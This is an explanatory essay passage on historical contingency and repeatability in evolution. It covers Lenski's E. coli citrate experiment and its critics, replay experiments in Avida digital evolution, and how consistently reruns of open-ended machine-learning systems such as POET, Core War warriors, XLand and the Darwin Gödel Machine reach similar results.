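Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) disputed this in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*. They grew ordinary *E. coli* in broth with citrate and little or nothing else to eat, so any cell able to use citrate had a very large advantage. They isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first useful changes appeared in as few as 12 generations, and improved versions within 100. The mutations were the same kinds as those in Ara-3. They concluded that the conditions in Lenski's flasks had made the trait rare, and that its appearance was not a unique evolutionary event.

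Lenski and Blount replied that they had never claimed the trait was out of reach under all conditions, only in the long-term experiment, where the cells get glucose every day and nothing forces them to live on citrate. The design of the replays supports them on this point. Early and late samples faced the same conditions, including plates with no food except citrate, so the conditions can't explain why only the late samples succeeded. But the challenge does show that anyone who calls a trait contingent needs to specify the conditions. A trait that depends on a lucky history under some conditions can be close to routine under others that reward it directly.

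In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) return to the dispute. They point out that Lenski at first thought all the populations were following one path, but changed his mind after citrate use appeared. They agree that no other population has evolved it in the 20 years since, and say this gives the impression that the route was contingent.

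The most useful evidence on the disagreement comes from Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. They engineered the switching-on mutation into strains from throughout the first 31,500 generations of Ara-3 and measured its effect on fitness. It was already slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, which is partly what the critics would expect. It didn't spread then because many other mutations brought larger gains on glucose, and cells carrying those would have outcompeted cells carrying it. Some of the mutations that spread instead made the switching-on mutation harmful. It had a realistic chance of spreading only after later mutations had restored its benefit and improvement on glucose had slowed.

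So the trait's history mattered. A mutation that could lead to it was available from the start, but selection for something else kept that mutation from spreading. This complicates the expectation that selected properties repeat. Citrate use was a large advantage once it worked well, and selection then spread it quickly. Still, eleven of the twelve populations never evolved it, because an advantage that comes only after several steps doesn't help cells at the first step. For a trait to evolve repeatedly, selection must also favour the early steps over the alternatives available at the time.

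### Replaying an extinction

Cells that couldn't use citrate survived beside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations, living on glucose and on substances that the citrate users released. Then they died out. Their extinction allowed a small-scale test of Gould's lottery.

In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) tested whether the extinction of bacteria that could not use citrate had been inevitable. They expected that it had, because they thought the citrate users had evolved into better competitors and driven the others out. They restarted the population from two frozen samples, one taken within 500 generations of the extinction and the other several thousand generations older, and ran 20 copies of each for 500 generations. The type that had gone extinct survived in all 40 copies. It could even reinvade the population that had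 lost it, so its niche still existed.

Bad luck at the daily transfer probably doesn't explain the loss, since thousands of cells of this type would have gone into each new flask. Turner and colleagues inferred that something had briefly gone wrong with the experimental conditions. If they are right, an unrecorded accident removed a type that had lasted for 10,000 generations and was still viable. We can't learn from the replays how often such losses occur in nature, but in this case inspecting the two types would not have revealed why the survivors won, which is close to what Gould claimed about the Cambrian.

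### Adaptation, chance and history

Biologists can see how much chance matters by comparing twelve populations with the same ancestor. To see how well selection overcomes existing differences, they need populations with different pasts, several copies of each, and a new environment for all of them. Michael Travisano, Judith Mongold, Albert Bennett and Lenski (1995) introduced this design in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*. They took one strain from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, started three new populations from each strain, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

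Adaptation is the change in the overall average between the start and the end. Chance shows up as differences among the three copies of one founder, since they share both a past and an environment. History shows up as differences between founders' groups, beyond what chance would produce. That last correction matters because the averages of small groups differ a little even when the founders have no lasting effect. If V is the variance of the founders' group averages, C² the variance among copies of the same founder, and r the number of copies, the variance due to history is

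H² = V − C²/r.

Invented figures for three founders show how this works. Fitness and cell size are both relative to a common standard. The example omits measurement error, which the real analysis also subtracts.

| Founder | Fitness at start | Fitness at end, three copies | Cell size at start | Cell size at end, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.38, 1.40, 1.42 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |
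| B | 1.00 | 1.39, 1.41, 1.43 | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 |
| C | 1.30 | 1.40, 1.42, 1.44 | 1.2 | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 |

Average fitness rises from 1.00 to 1.41, so adaptation contributes 0.41. Copies of the same founder have a standard deviation of 0.02, which measures chance. The group averages, one for each founder, are 1.40, 1.41 and 1.42, with a variance of 0.0001. Chance alone would give a variance of 0.00013 (0.02²/3), so the estimate for history is zero, although the founders began with a standard deviation of 0.30. For cell size, adaptation and chance each contribute only 0.1. The group averages are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, with a variance of 0.04. Subtracting the variance due to chance (0.1²/3) leaves about 0.037, so history contributes a standard deviation of 0.19, almost as large as the founders' initial 0.20.

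In the actual experiment, the founders differed considerably in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations the populations had reached similar fitness whatever their past. Cell size, which was only weakly connected to fitness, depended much more on history and chance. A second experiment, on adaptation to temperature, found the same difference between fitness and cell size.

This is the clearest experimental evidence for the distinction between selected and unselected properties. Selection nearly eliminated the lineages' differences in fitness but did much less to reduce their differences in cell size. The distinction is one of degree, though. Cells grew larger in all twelve of Lenski's original populations, so selection on glucose probably affects size, either directly or through a related trait. Even a weak connection to fitness can make a trait change in the same direction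 across populations, though by different amounts.

Selection acts less directly on how the bacteria grow on foods they have never encountered, which is the bacterial counterpart of off-distribution behaviour. Travisano and Lenski (1996), in *Long-Term Experimental Evolution in Escherichia coli. IV*, tested a strain from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations, on glucose and on eleven other nutrients. All twelve had improved by similar amounts on glucose. They had also improved fairly evenly on nutrients that enter the cell by the same route as glucose, but on nutrients that enter by other routes there was little consistent improvement and much more variation. The twelve strains fell into at least six distinct types, which tests on glucose alone would have given no reason to suspect.

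Other experiments don't all follow this pattern. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) supports it. Lineages of a plant virus with different pasts evolved similar traits in a common host, while their genes still reflected their origins. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories during a two-step evolution experiment with bacteria* (2016) found nearly the reverse in *E. coli* that evolved in four different environments for 1,000 generations and then in a single new one for another 1,000. Final fitness still depended on a population's first environment, but the genes that mutated in the new environment did not. The second stage may have been too short for selection to remove the fitness differences, although the same number of generations had been enough on maltose. Either way, selection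 doesn't erase history at a fixed rate, so a property under selection can still carry traces of its past.

### Predictable fitness, unpredictable mutations

An experiment with yeast suggests why repeated runs can reach similar fitness through different mutations. In *Global epistasis makes adaptation predictable despite sequence-level stochasticity*, Sergey Kryazhimskiy, Daniel Rice, Elizabeth Jerison and Michael Desai (2014) founded ten populations from each of 64 closely related strains and let all 640 evolve for 500 generations. Populations whose founders had low fitness generally gained more fitness than those whose founders had high fitness.

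Kryazhimskiy and colleagues sequenced 104 evolved strains and found that the founder's genes made little difference to which mutations came next. They then built combinations of mutations and measured their effects. The same beneficial mutation helped less in a strain that was already fit. Biologists call this pattern diminishing returns. It is a form of epistasis, the dependence of one mutation's effect on other mutations.

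Diminishing returns narrow the fitness gaps between populations. Suppose a mutation adds 6% to the fitness of a slow strain but only 2% to that of a fast one, and that most other beneficial mutations also help fitter strains less. The slow strain then tends to catch up, whichever mutations it gets. Its current fitness therefore predicts its progress over the next few hundred generations much better than the details of its history do. Fitness is predictable in this way because many different mutations can increase it. Citrate use, by contrast, needed a particular sequence of genetic changes, and other common mutations could not substitute for them.

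Repetition and contingency can also occur together, even in one set of genes. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency* (2024) followed populations that received no new food for six years. The same genes mutated repeatedly in separate populations. But about a third of the repeatedly mutated sites showed signs that a mutation there was more or less likely in lineages that already had a mutation at another of these sites. A population could therefore be very likely to acquire each of several common mutations at some point, while its earlier mutations still affected which it acquired next.

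Lenski's populations show similar turnover. In two studies he described on the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's website in 2022, teams disrupted genes throughout the genomes of the ancestor and several evolved strains, then tracked hundreds of thousands of the mutants. After 50,000 generations, the overall mix of harmful, neutral and helpful effects had hardly changed. But the set of genes the bacteria could not live without had changed substantially, often in the same way in several populations. The set of genes in which a mutation could still be beneficial had also changed quickly. A list of the useful mutations at one point in a run therefore soon goes out of date, even while fitness continues along much the same curve.

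## When does an outcome become likely during a run of digital evolution?

Lenski's team used frozen samples to show that something in the first 20,000 generations had made citrate use more likely to evolve. Finding the exact generation would mean restarting the population many times from each point in its history, which is more than a laboratory can manage. Researchers can do this with digital evolution, where the population consists of computer programs that copy themselves or compete to solve a problem, because they can save the whole population at any moment and restart it thousands of times.

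According to *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*, Avida is the most widely used software for this research. Each organism in Avida is a short program whose instructions are its genome, and it runs on its own simulated processor. Some of the instructions copy the genome, and random copying errors act as mutations. The experimenter chooses logical operations to reward, and a program that performs one runs faster and so copies itself sooner. Space is limited, so each new copy overwrites an existing program.

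*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes runs of digital evolution as real instances of evolution, because the programs vary, pass on their variations, and survive or die depending on what they do. The programs are much simpler than living things. Ferguson (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, notes that digital populations are limited to tens of thousands of organisms and that open-ended evolution "remains elusive" in software. In the experiments below, the experimenters fixed the rewards in advance, so the evidence concerns reruns of fairly narrow searches.

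### How much the past matters

Taylor and Hallam (1998) made one of the first systematic comparisons in *Replaying the Tape*. They ran Cosmos, a platform similar to Avida, 19 times with the same ancestors and settings, changing only the random seed. The runs were very similar in some respects, such as the age at which programs died. But each run differed significantly from roughly a third to a half of the other runs on measures such as population diversity and program length.

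Those differences almost disappeared when Taylor and Hallam compared how much each measure changed between one sample and the next. They inferred that the runs behaved in the same general way and that small differences had accumulated. Similarly, two people who toss a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right follow the same rule but usually end up in different places. The inference is tentative because the test used only ten sample points from each run and could have missed moderate differences in the rate of change.

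Taylor and Hallam also worked out how many runs an experimenter needs. If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of resembling the original, the chance that *n* reruns all resemble it is at most (2/3)ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% at eight reruns, or nine runs including the original. Nine runs are enough to reveal common differences but not rare ones. An outcome that occurs in three runs out of 1,000 has less than a 3% chance of appearing in at least one of the nine.

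*Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) used the design of the bacterial maltose experiment to study digital organisms. The populations adapted quickly to new environments, but their earlier history still affected their fitness. History mattered more when the new environment resembled the old one.

Bundy, Ofria and Lenski varied the length of that history in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (2021). Travisano and his colleagues had suggested that a long enough history might have effects that even intense selection could not erase. To test this, Bundy and colleagues evolved ten Avida populations from one ancestor for an average of about 66,000 generations, rewarding 38 logical operations. They took the most common program from each population at an early, a middle and a late point, with the late point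 25 times as far into the run as the early one. Each of these 30 programs founded ten new populations in each of two new environments, for 600 populations in all. One environment rewarded the original 38 operations and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

In the environment that kept the old rewards, adaptation contributed several times as much as history to the final fitness of populations with a short past, but history contributed at least as much as adaptation in populations with the longest past. In the environment with only new rewards, adaptation came to outweigh even the longest history within the first few percent of the second stage. The descendants of all ten original populations showed this difference between the environments. If either direction of difference were equally likely, all ten would agree only about once in 500 tries.

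The old rewards preserved whatever lead a population already had, and those leads had grown more unequal over time. These leads were of little use once the old operations stopped earning rewards. Part of the result is simply arithmetic, because a population with a long history had fewer of the old operations left to discover and so had less to gain. The effect of a long history depends on whether selection still favours what the population has already evolved, so a long history doesn't make populations harder to change in general.

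The ten original populations faced identical rewards and all became much fitter, but their fitness levels grew further apart as the run went on, even though selection acted directly on fitness. Genome length was under little selection and, as expected, varied with no consistent direction of change. Its final value depended mostly on history and chance.

### How to measure the chance of an outcome

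Three points in each population's history are too few to show when a particular outcome became likely. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) describes a five-step method for finding that moment.

1. **Choose an outcome and a run that reached it.** The outcome should be rare. If 50 fresh populations out of 50 solve a problem, success was already close to certain at the start, and there is no later turning point to find.
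2. **Save snapshots of the run.** A full snapshot contains every program and, where it matters, each program's position. To save storage, the experimenter can record little at first and then repeat the interesting run with its original seed and full recording switched on.
3. **Restart many copies from each snapshot.** Each copy gets a new seed, and all other settings stay the same. A copy that starts at generation 300 of a 1,000-generation run gets 700 more generations, so that all copies have the same deadline.
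4. **Measure the results.** The share of copies that reach the outcome is the potentiation of the population at that point.
5. **Look for jumps.** A sharp rise in potentiation between two snapshots means that something in between made the outcome more likely.

Ferguson and Lalejini distinguish such a potentiating event from the actualizing event, which directly produces the outcome. In the citrate population, the actualizing event was the mutation that switched the trait on, and the potentiating events were the earlier changes that gave this mutation a chance to spread.

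Let *P*ₜ be the chance that the population at generation *t* succeeds by the deadline. Because the deadline is the same for every generation, *P*ₜ is the average of the chances after every possible next generation, or *P*ₜ = E[*P*ₜ₊₁]. Possible rises and falls must therefore balance, which makes a large jump from a low chance unlikely. If the chance is now 1%, the next generation has at most a 1 in 40 chance of raising it to 40% or more, because otherwise the average would exceed 1%.

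If a run starts with a low chance of success and ends in success, that chance must have risen at some point, so the rise alone is not a finding. Replays can show whether the chance rose gradually or suddenly, and whether the population's performance improved at the same time.

### Three populations that solved a problem

Ferguson and Lalejini demonstrated the method on a small programming task. A program receives a whole number and must label it small if below 1,000, large if above 2,000, and neither otherwise. They started 1,000 populations of 500 random programs each and let them evolve for 200 generations. A program's fitness was the percentage of 100 training examples it answered correctly.

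Only three populations produced a perfect solution. In 529 of the others, the best program finished at exactly 75%, where populations often got stuck. Ferguson and Lalejini labelled the three successful populations A, B and C, then replayed each one 100 times from every generation up to the solution.

The best program in Population A scored 48% until generation 28, when the best score jumped to 75%. This was by far the most visible improvement in the early part of the run, but it hardly changed the chance of finding a solution. That chance jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39, while the best score stayed at 75%. By generation 57, almost every copy of the population went on to find the solution, although the original population didn't find it until generation 75.

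Population B's best score also went from 48% to 75%, and for a long time its chance of success fluctuated between 0% and 13%. At generation 93, that chance jumped from 5% to 62%. The best score rose this time, but only from 75% to 76%. Population C's best score got past 75% without making success more likely, and its chance of success fell substantially at times. Its best score then stayed at 99% until generation 170, when its chance of success jumped. It found the solution two generations later.

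The big jumps are too large to be sampling noise. With 100 copies, an estimate near 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The estimates are much less informative when the chance is close to zero. If a population's chance of success were about three in 1,000, the same as a fresh population's, 100 copies would produce no successes roughly three times out of four. A tenfold increase from 0.1% to 1% would therefore be very hard to detect.

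The score was a poor guide to the turning point in all three populations. In Population A, the largest early gain in score barely affected the chance of a solution, which later rose most at a step where the score didn't change. In Population B, the score and the chance rose together, but the score rose by only one point, which would be easy to overlook beside the earlier gain of 27 points. Population C still had a low chance of finishing when its score was 99%. The score measures what the best program can do now, whereas the chance of success also depends on which further changes the whole population can reach.

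Ferguson and Lalejini looked for the causes by tracing the programs' ancestry. At the largest jump, the main lineage had acquired two mutations in Population B, two in Population C, and none in Population A, so the cause of Population A's jump is still unknown. It may have been which programs happened to reproduce. Such events can also change a population's prospects, but most replay studies have looked only for mutations.

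### A harmful mutation that made learning likely

An earlier replay study, *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (Ferguson and Ofria, 2023), examined a more complex outcome, associative learning. Ferguson and Ofria evolved Avida programs that had to follow a path with left and right turns. A number signalled each turn, but the numbers for left and right were set at random for each organism, so a program couldn't inherit their meaning and had to learn it. The first turn was always a left, so the best strategy was to remember the first turn signal as "left" and treat the other as "right".

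Each additional correct move raised a program's fitness by 25%, yet only 16 of the 200 runs ended with programs that learned. In 140 runs, the programs instead evolved error correction, getting one kind of turn wrong every time and then recovering. As with citrate use in the bacteria, a large eventual reward did not make learning likely to evolve.

Ferguson and Ofria replayed four of the lineages that had learned. They restarted 50 copies from every 50th step of a lineage, where a step is a change in the genome between parent and offspring. They then replayed every step in the stretch where potentiation had risen most. In each lineage, a single step accounted for a large part of the rise.

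| Lineage | Immediate effect of the step on fitness | Change in the chance of evolving learning | Steps until learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Rose to 92% | 53 |
| B | Beneficial | Rose from 44% to 80% | 91 |
| C | Harmful | Rose by 64 percentage points | 26 |
| D | None | Rose by 50 percentage points | 8 |

Before the harmful mutation in lineage C, programs told the two signals apart by checking which number was smaller. Since the numbers were random, this worked only half the time. The mutation replaced that check with a test for whether two numbers were equal, which didn't depend on which signal got the smaller number. At first the mutation disrupted the existing strategy and lowered fitness. Six steps later, another mutation combined with it to raise fitness far above its earlier level, and full learning followed.

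In lineage A, one mutation had no immediate effect but raised the chance that learning would evolve above 50%. Over the next 48 steps, the chance dropped back to about 20%. The programs at that stage had a section of code that could store the signal for a left turn, but they weren't yet using the stored signal. Selection therefore did not preserve the code, and mutations could break it up without reducing fitness. Later mutations had to build a replacement.

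With 50 copies per point, each estimate has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, and picking the largest of many changes tends to exaggerate its size. Ferguson and Ofria also chose lineages that were quick to replay, which might not be typical. Ferguson later replayed 50 more learning lineages and found a significant rise at a single step in all of them, so sudden jumps are evidently common for this trait in Avida. Ferguson also reports that Covert and colleagues (2013) automatically reversed harmful mutations as they arose and compared the results with ordinary runs. They found that harmful mutations can make complex traits more likely to evolve.

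### Changing one event at a time

An ordinary replay narrows the turning point to an interval, but several things may have changed within it. To separate these changes, Ferguson and Lalejini propose engineered replays, in which the experimenter restarts the run from a state that never occurred in the original run or changes one of the run's settings.

Population B is an obvious candidate for testing mutations separately, because its main lineage acquired two just as the chance of success jumped from 5% to 62%. The experimenter would build one version of the population with only the first mutation and another with only the second, then replay evolution from both versions and from the original states. If the first mutation alone gave a 60% chance and the second alone gave 5%, the first would explain nearly all of the jump. If each alone left the chance at 5%, the jump would have required both.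 Ferguson and Lalejini suggest this test but haven't yet run it.

The same approach works for events other than mutations. Ferguson used replays to study how populations get through a series of harmful mutations to reach a beneficial one. Populations spread out in space were more likely to do this while another beneficial mutation was spreading, and mutations near the edge of the advancing group had an especially large effect. Shuffling the organisms' positions lowered the chance of success without changing which organisms were present, so their arrangement must have contributed.

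### Costs and limits

The demonstration needed roughly 37,000 replays to analyse three short runs of a small system. Ferguson and Lalejini think the method is probably impractical for systems in which even one run takes a lot of computation. An experimenter can reduce the number of replays by starting with widely spaced snapshots and then examining only the intervals where potentiation changes most, but this would miss a brief rise and fall between two snapshots. Saving only a sample of each population reduces storage but can bias the results.

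Replays are also done in retrospect, because measuring a population's prospects during a run would take longer than letting the run finish. At least one run must already have reached the outcome. Otherwise the replays would probably all fail and give an estimate of zero at every point, which can't distinguish an impossible outcome from a very rare one.

Nobody yet knows whether a turning point found in one population helps predict what will happen in others. Ferguson and Lalejini leave open whether making the same event more likely would raise the success rate of new runs, even in the same system. The four lineages in Avida are of little help here, since their decisive mutations had no obvious property in common and did not stand out from other mutations when they first occurred.

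## Do separate runs of open-ended machine-learning systems find the same things?

Replay experiments on Ferguson and Lalejini's scale are impractical for most machine-learning systems that generate their own tasks or agents. One run of POET, which breeds obstacle courses and walking robots together, took about ten days on 256 processor cores (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*). One run of 80 rounds in which coding agents rewrote their own code took about two weeks (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). Replaying that run 100 times from every round, one replay after another, would take roughly 150 years. Each team used only three runs to test how well its results repeat.

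Open-ended systems have features that could drive reruns apart and features that could pull them together. Many can do either, depending on the details.

| Feature | How it could widen differences between runs | How it could narrow them |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | A chance find opens routes that other runs never reach | Several different finds may lead to the same product |
| Archive | Early finds leave more descendants | One bad step doesn't destroy the alternatives |
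| Adapting rivals | Each side trains against whatever the other happened to invent | Facing many rivals exposes every weakness |
| Tasks that respond to the agent | An agent's early strengths affect what it practises next | The system can turn to skills the agent lacks |
| Filter on tasks | It rejects tasks that the current agents can't yet attempt | It keeps every run at a similar level of difficulty |
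| Broad range of tasks | Agents have more ways to specialise | No single lucky task counts for much |
| One language model writing every variant | A rare suggestion may appear in only one run | All runs draw on the same common ideas |

### Obstacle courses and stepping stones

POET describes each course by a few numbers, which set the heights of its stumps, the widths of its gaps and the roughness of its ground. A mutation changes some of these numbers. A robot earns points mainly for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and it solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. The program can mutate a course to make new ones once the robot paired with it scores 200. It keeps a new course only if the robot starting on it scores between 50 and 300, and it gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones. If a robot happens to be good at gaps, more gap courses will meet the 50-point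 minimum. Once those courses become easy, though, robots score above 300 on them, so the program rejects them, and its priority for novelty favours other obstacles.

POET can transfer robots between courses in both directions. In one case, a robot on flat ground had learned to move in a kneeling position. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it often stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing robot back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The kneeling robot reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off and trained the kneeling robot for another 3,000 rounds, its gait hardly changed.

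The better gait on flat ground therefore depended on a detour through a different course. The gait still needn't be rare across runs, because POET has so few kinds of obstacle that most runs probably produce a course with small stumps fairly early, and a robot might also learn to stand on many other courses.

The same caution applies to the best-known result about POET, that direct training fails. Wang and colleagues took difficult courses that POET had produced and solved, then trained new robots on them from scratch, with five attempts per course. On courses with wide gaps, rugged hills and high stumps, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, respectively. The robots learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Robots did better when they started on flat ground and the difficulty rose gradually towards that of the chosen course. With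 as much training as POET had used, they often solved the easier courses but fell well short on the harder ones.

These comparisons show that a robot's path affects what it can learn, but not how many paths would work. They also favour POET, because the researchers chose the courses after POET had solved them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some analysis after the fact is hard to avoid when an algorithm has no preset target. An informative test would be to try the robots from one run of POET on the hardest courses from another. If those robots failed too, each run would have found skills that the other lacked.

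For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues made three independent runs in which courses could include gaps, stumps and rough ground. They called a course "challenging" if one of the three obstacles passed a high threshold, "very challenging" if two did, and "extremely challenging" if all three did. Every run produced courses at all three levels and robots that solved them. Each run also tested about 19,000 transfers of a robot to another course, and the newcomer replaced the resident robot at similar rates (54%, 49% and 49%). In three more runs with transfers turned off, no robot solved an extremely challenging course.

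Three successes in three runs don't establish that POET is reliable, since an outcome with a 37% chance per run would appear in all three about one time in 20. Wang and colleagues also report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ for the claim that POET covers more of the space of possible courses with transfers than without. This overstates the evidence, because their test counts 3,000 sampled points in that space as separate observations, while the data come from only three runs with transfers and three without. If transfers made no difference and three of the six runs happened to succeed, the three successes would all be runs with transfers one time in 20.

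The comparison is also coarse. Every extremely challenging course has wide gaps, high stumps and rough ground by definition, so any two runs that reach this level must share those features. The results don't show whether robots in different runs jumped the gaps in the same way or acquired their skills in the same order. The courses also can't differ much, because each obstacle has a maximum size and the search tends to move away from flat ground. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up by much of the same team, aimed at the unbounded invention of challenges. Reruns of such a system could presumably diverge in more ways.

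### Rivals that adapt to each other

Agents in POET are challenged by terrain, while those in hide-and-seek are challenged by other agents that are also learning. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated hiders and seekers with rewards based only on the game. They found six phases of strategy, each putting new pressure on the other team. For example, agents learned to build shelters from movable boxes, which led their opponents to discover that they could use ramps to get over obstacles.

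Part of that order follows from the game itself. A seeker has little use for a ramp until there is something to climb over, so runs in which seekers learn to use ramps this way have probably gone through shelters first. But a run could stall before the hiders build a shelter, or develop differently if they find another defence. Measuring how often either happens would take many runs with new seeds and a count of how many reached each phase.

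The best data on this kind of arms race come from Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and compete to crash each other. A warrior can overwrite its rivals' instructions, copy itself or scan the memory for targets. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. Each run begins with one human-written warrior. In every round, the system searches for a new warrior that does well against the run's earlier champions, then adds the winner to the list of opponents.

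A warrior's fitness depends on how long it survives and how quickly it eliminates the others. In a battle between *N* warriors, the simulator awards *N* points evenly over time and splits them among the warriors still running. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, they share the first point equally and the survivor gets all of the second, so the result is 1.5 to 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues made 96 independent runs, each starting from a different warrior, and compared the runs by behaviour and by code. To measure behaviour, they had each champion fight 317 human-written warriors one at a time and recorded its fitness in every battle. To compare code, they used a model that turns each program's text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.

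Over successive rounds, the champions defeated or tied with a growing share of the human-written warriors. The champions of different runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed about as varied across runs as before. Lenski's bacteria likewise reached similar fitness through different mutations.

Kumar and colleagues describe the convergence as weak. It doesn't appear in every run and is visible only in statistics across many runs. Variation declines roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it would fall about as much between rounds 10 and 100 as it did in the first ten rounds, and by about the same amount again between rounds 100 and 1,000.

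The runs started from different warriors, so they were not exact reruns. Their convergence is more impressive because it happened despite differences in both starting point and luck. But with only one run per starting warrior, we can't tell how much of the remaining variation came from the starting point and how much from luck. The bacterial maltose experiment could separate the two because it had three copies of every founder.

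Each run also changed more slowly as it went on. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because each new champion joins a longer list of opponents and so changes the competition less. But runs can slow down without becoming alike, as the Pólya urns do. The researchers did not expect separate runs to converge, and they suggest that most warriors evolve towards a general-purpose way of playing Core War.

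Better battle results alone could explain at least some of this convergence. Behaviour is measured as a list of battle results, and those results improved in all the runs. If every champion beat every human-written warrior, their lists would look very similar even if some won by copying themselves and others by overwriting their rivals. The runs may therefore have converged more in their scores than in their strategies. Warriors from late in the runs still used visibly different strategies.

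Adapting rivals can also lead a run into cycles, because in some sets of three warriors A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A run that trains only against the latest champion can keep going round such a loop, so its final product depends partly on when it stops. When Kumar and colleagues had warriors train against up to ten earlier champions instead of one, the number of these loops fell by 77%. Rivals are therefore more likely to amplify accidents if the system stops training against old opponents. Even with a single opponent, though, the champions became more general over time.

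### Training on thousands of tasks

A wide range of tasks should reduce the influence of any one lucky task. XLand, a 3D simulated world built by DeepMind, offers a wider range than POET. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a world, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. Goals combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The system generates tasks based on how well the agents perform and trains the agents in successive generations. Each generation first learns from the previous one and also provides new players to train against.

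The resulting agent scored on every test task that humans could solve, including games it had never encountered. It had also learned general habits, such as trying things out until it reaches a state that satisfies its goal. Separate runs may well converge on such habits because they are useful in many different tasks. Runs could still differ in choices that rarely affect the outcome, such as which of two equally good routes to take.

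The rerun question is harder to answer for XLand because agents in later generations inherit skills from earlier ones. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared ancestry, like the agreement among Caribbean anoles. A proper rerun would have to start from the first generation. The same would apply to any lineage of agents trained with AdA, XLand's 2023 successor, if later agents learned from earlier ones. Because AdA learns to adapt to unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts, runs could also be compared on how their agents adapt. Two runs could produce agents that succeed equally often after practice but explore a new task differently.

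In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2022), McKee, Leibo and colleagues measured how the variety of training tasks affects the spread between runs. They trained agents on four multiplayer games, using 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels, with ten independent runs for each number of levels (nine in Capture the Flag). The variance in training scores fell considerably as the number of levels rose.

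The levels differed between runs, so this result may not show that variety reduces the effect of chance on learning. In one game, players gather apples, and some levels contain more apples than others. McKee and colleagues think such differences probably explain the wide spread among runs trained on a single level. Suppose the achievable score varies between levels with a standard deviation of 10 points, and training is otherwise repeatable. Scores would then have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs trained on one level each, but 1 point across runs trained on 100 levels each (10/√100). The variance would fall a hundredfold even though chance had no effect on learning in either case. Giving every run the same levels and changing only the seed would avoid this problem.

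The experiment has a second result that bears more directly on reruns. McKee and colleagues also trained agents together in groups of different sizes and measured how often two agents from a group would choose different actions in the same situation. Larger groups were more varied in all four games. They attribute this partly to the agents' random starting weights and to their separate exploration. In two of the games, however, agents from large, varied groups earned no more and no less than agents from the smallest ones. The reward left room for several ways of playing, and the agents spread out among them. (Some of the measured variety may be unimportant, since different actions can lead to the same result.)

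### One language model proposing every change

When a language model writes the variants, all runs draw on the same store of ideas. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model reads the record of a task the parent agent failed and proposes one general improvement for the parent to make. The improvements in the published run included viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and trying a problem several times and choosing the best attempt.

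Common ideas will probably appear in every run. If the model suggests a better file editor in 10% of cases, the chance that it does so at least once in 80 rounds is 1 − 0.9⁸⁰, or more than 99.9%. An idea that it suggests only once in 1,000 cases has less than an 8% chance of appearing. Runs that share a model should therefore repeat the ordinary improvements, but may differ in whether they find a rare one that later improvements depend on. These figures assume that the chance stays constant, whereas in practice each suggestion depends on the current agent and the task it failed.

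The way the system chooses parents also limits the influence of early success. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where *a* is its share of solved tasks and *n* is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. After nine working offspring, the better agent's weight has dropped to 0.05 and the two are nearly equal. Its family may still dominate, because each of those offspring joins the archive and can become a parent itself.

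Zhang and colleagues show that a run can depend heavily on a single branch. In their run on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. Two of the steps in its ancestry lowered the score before later changes raised it again. Another large group of improvements descended from one agent in the archive of earlier agents. A version without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent, ended at 23%. The archive evidently protects a run from an unlucky modification. But we don't know whether other runs would find an agent that led to as many improvements. Replays started before and after that agent appeared would measure this.

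Zhang and colleagues ran the system three times on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, to check its stability. Mean accuracy was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. If they used their usual set of 50 tasks, the runs must have solved 19, 21 and 21 tasks, because no other three results give those figures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system gives consistent results.

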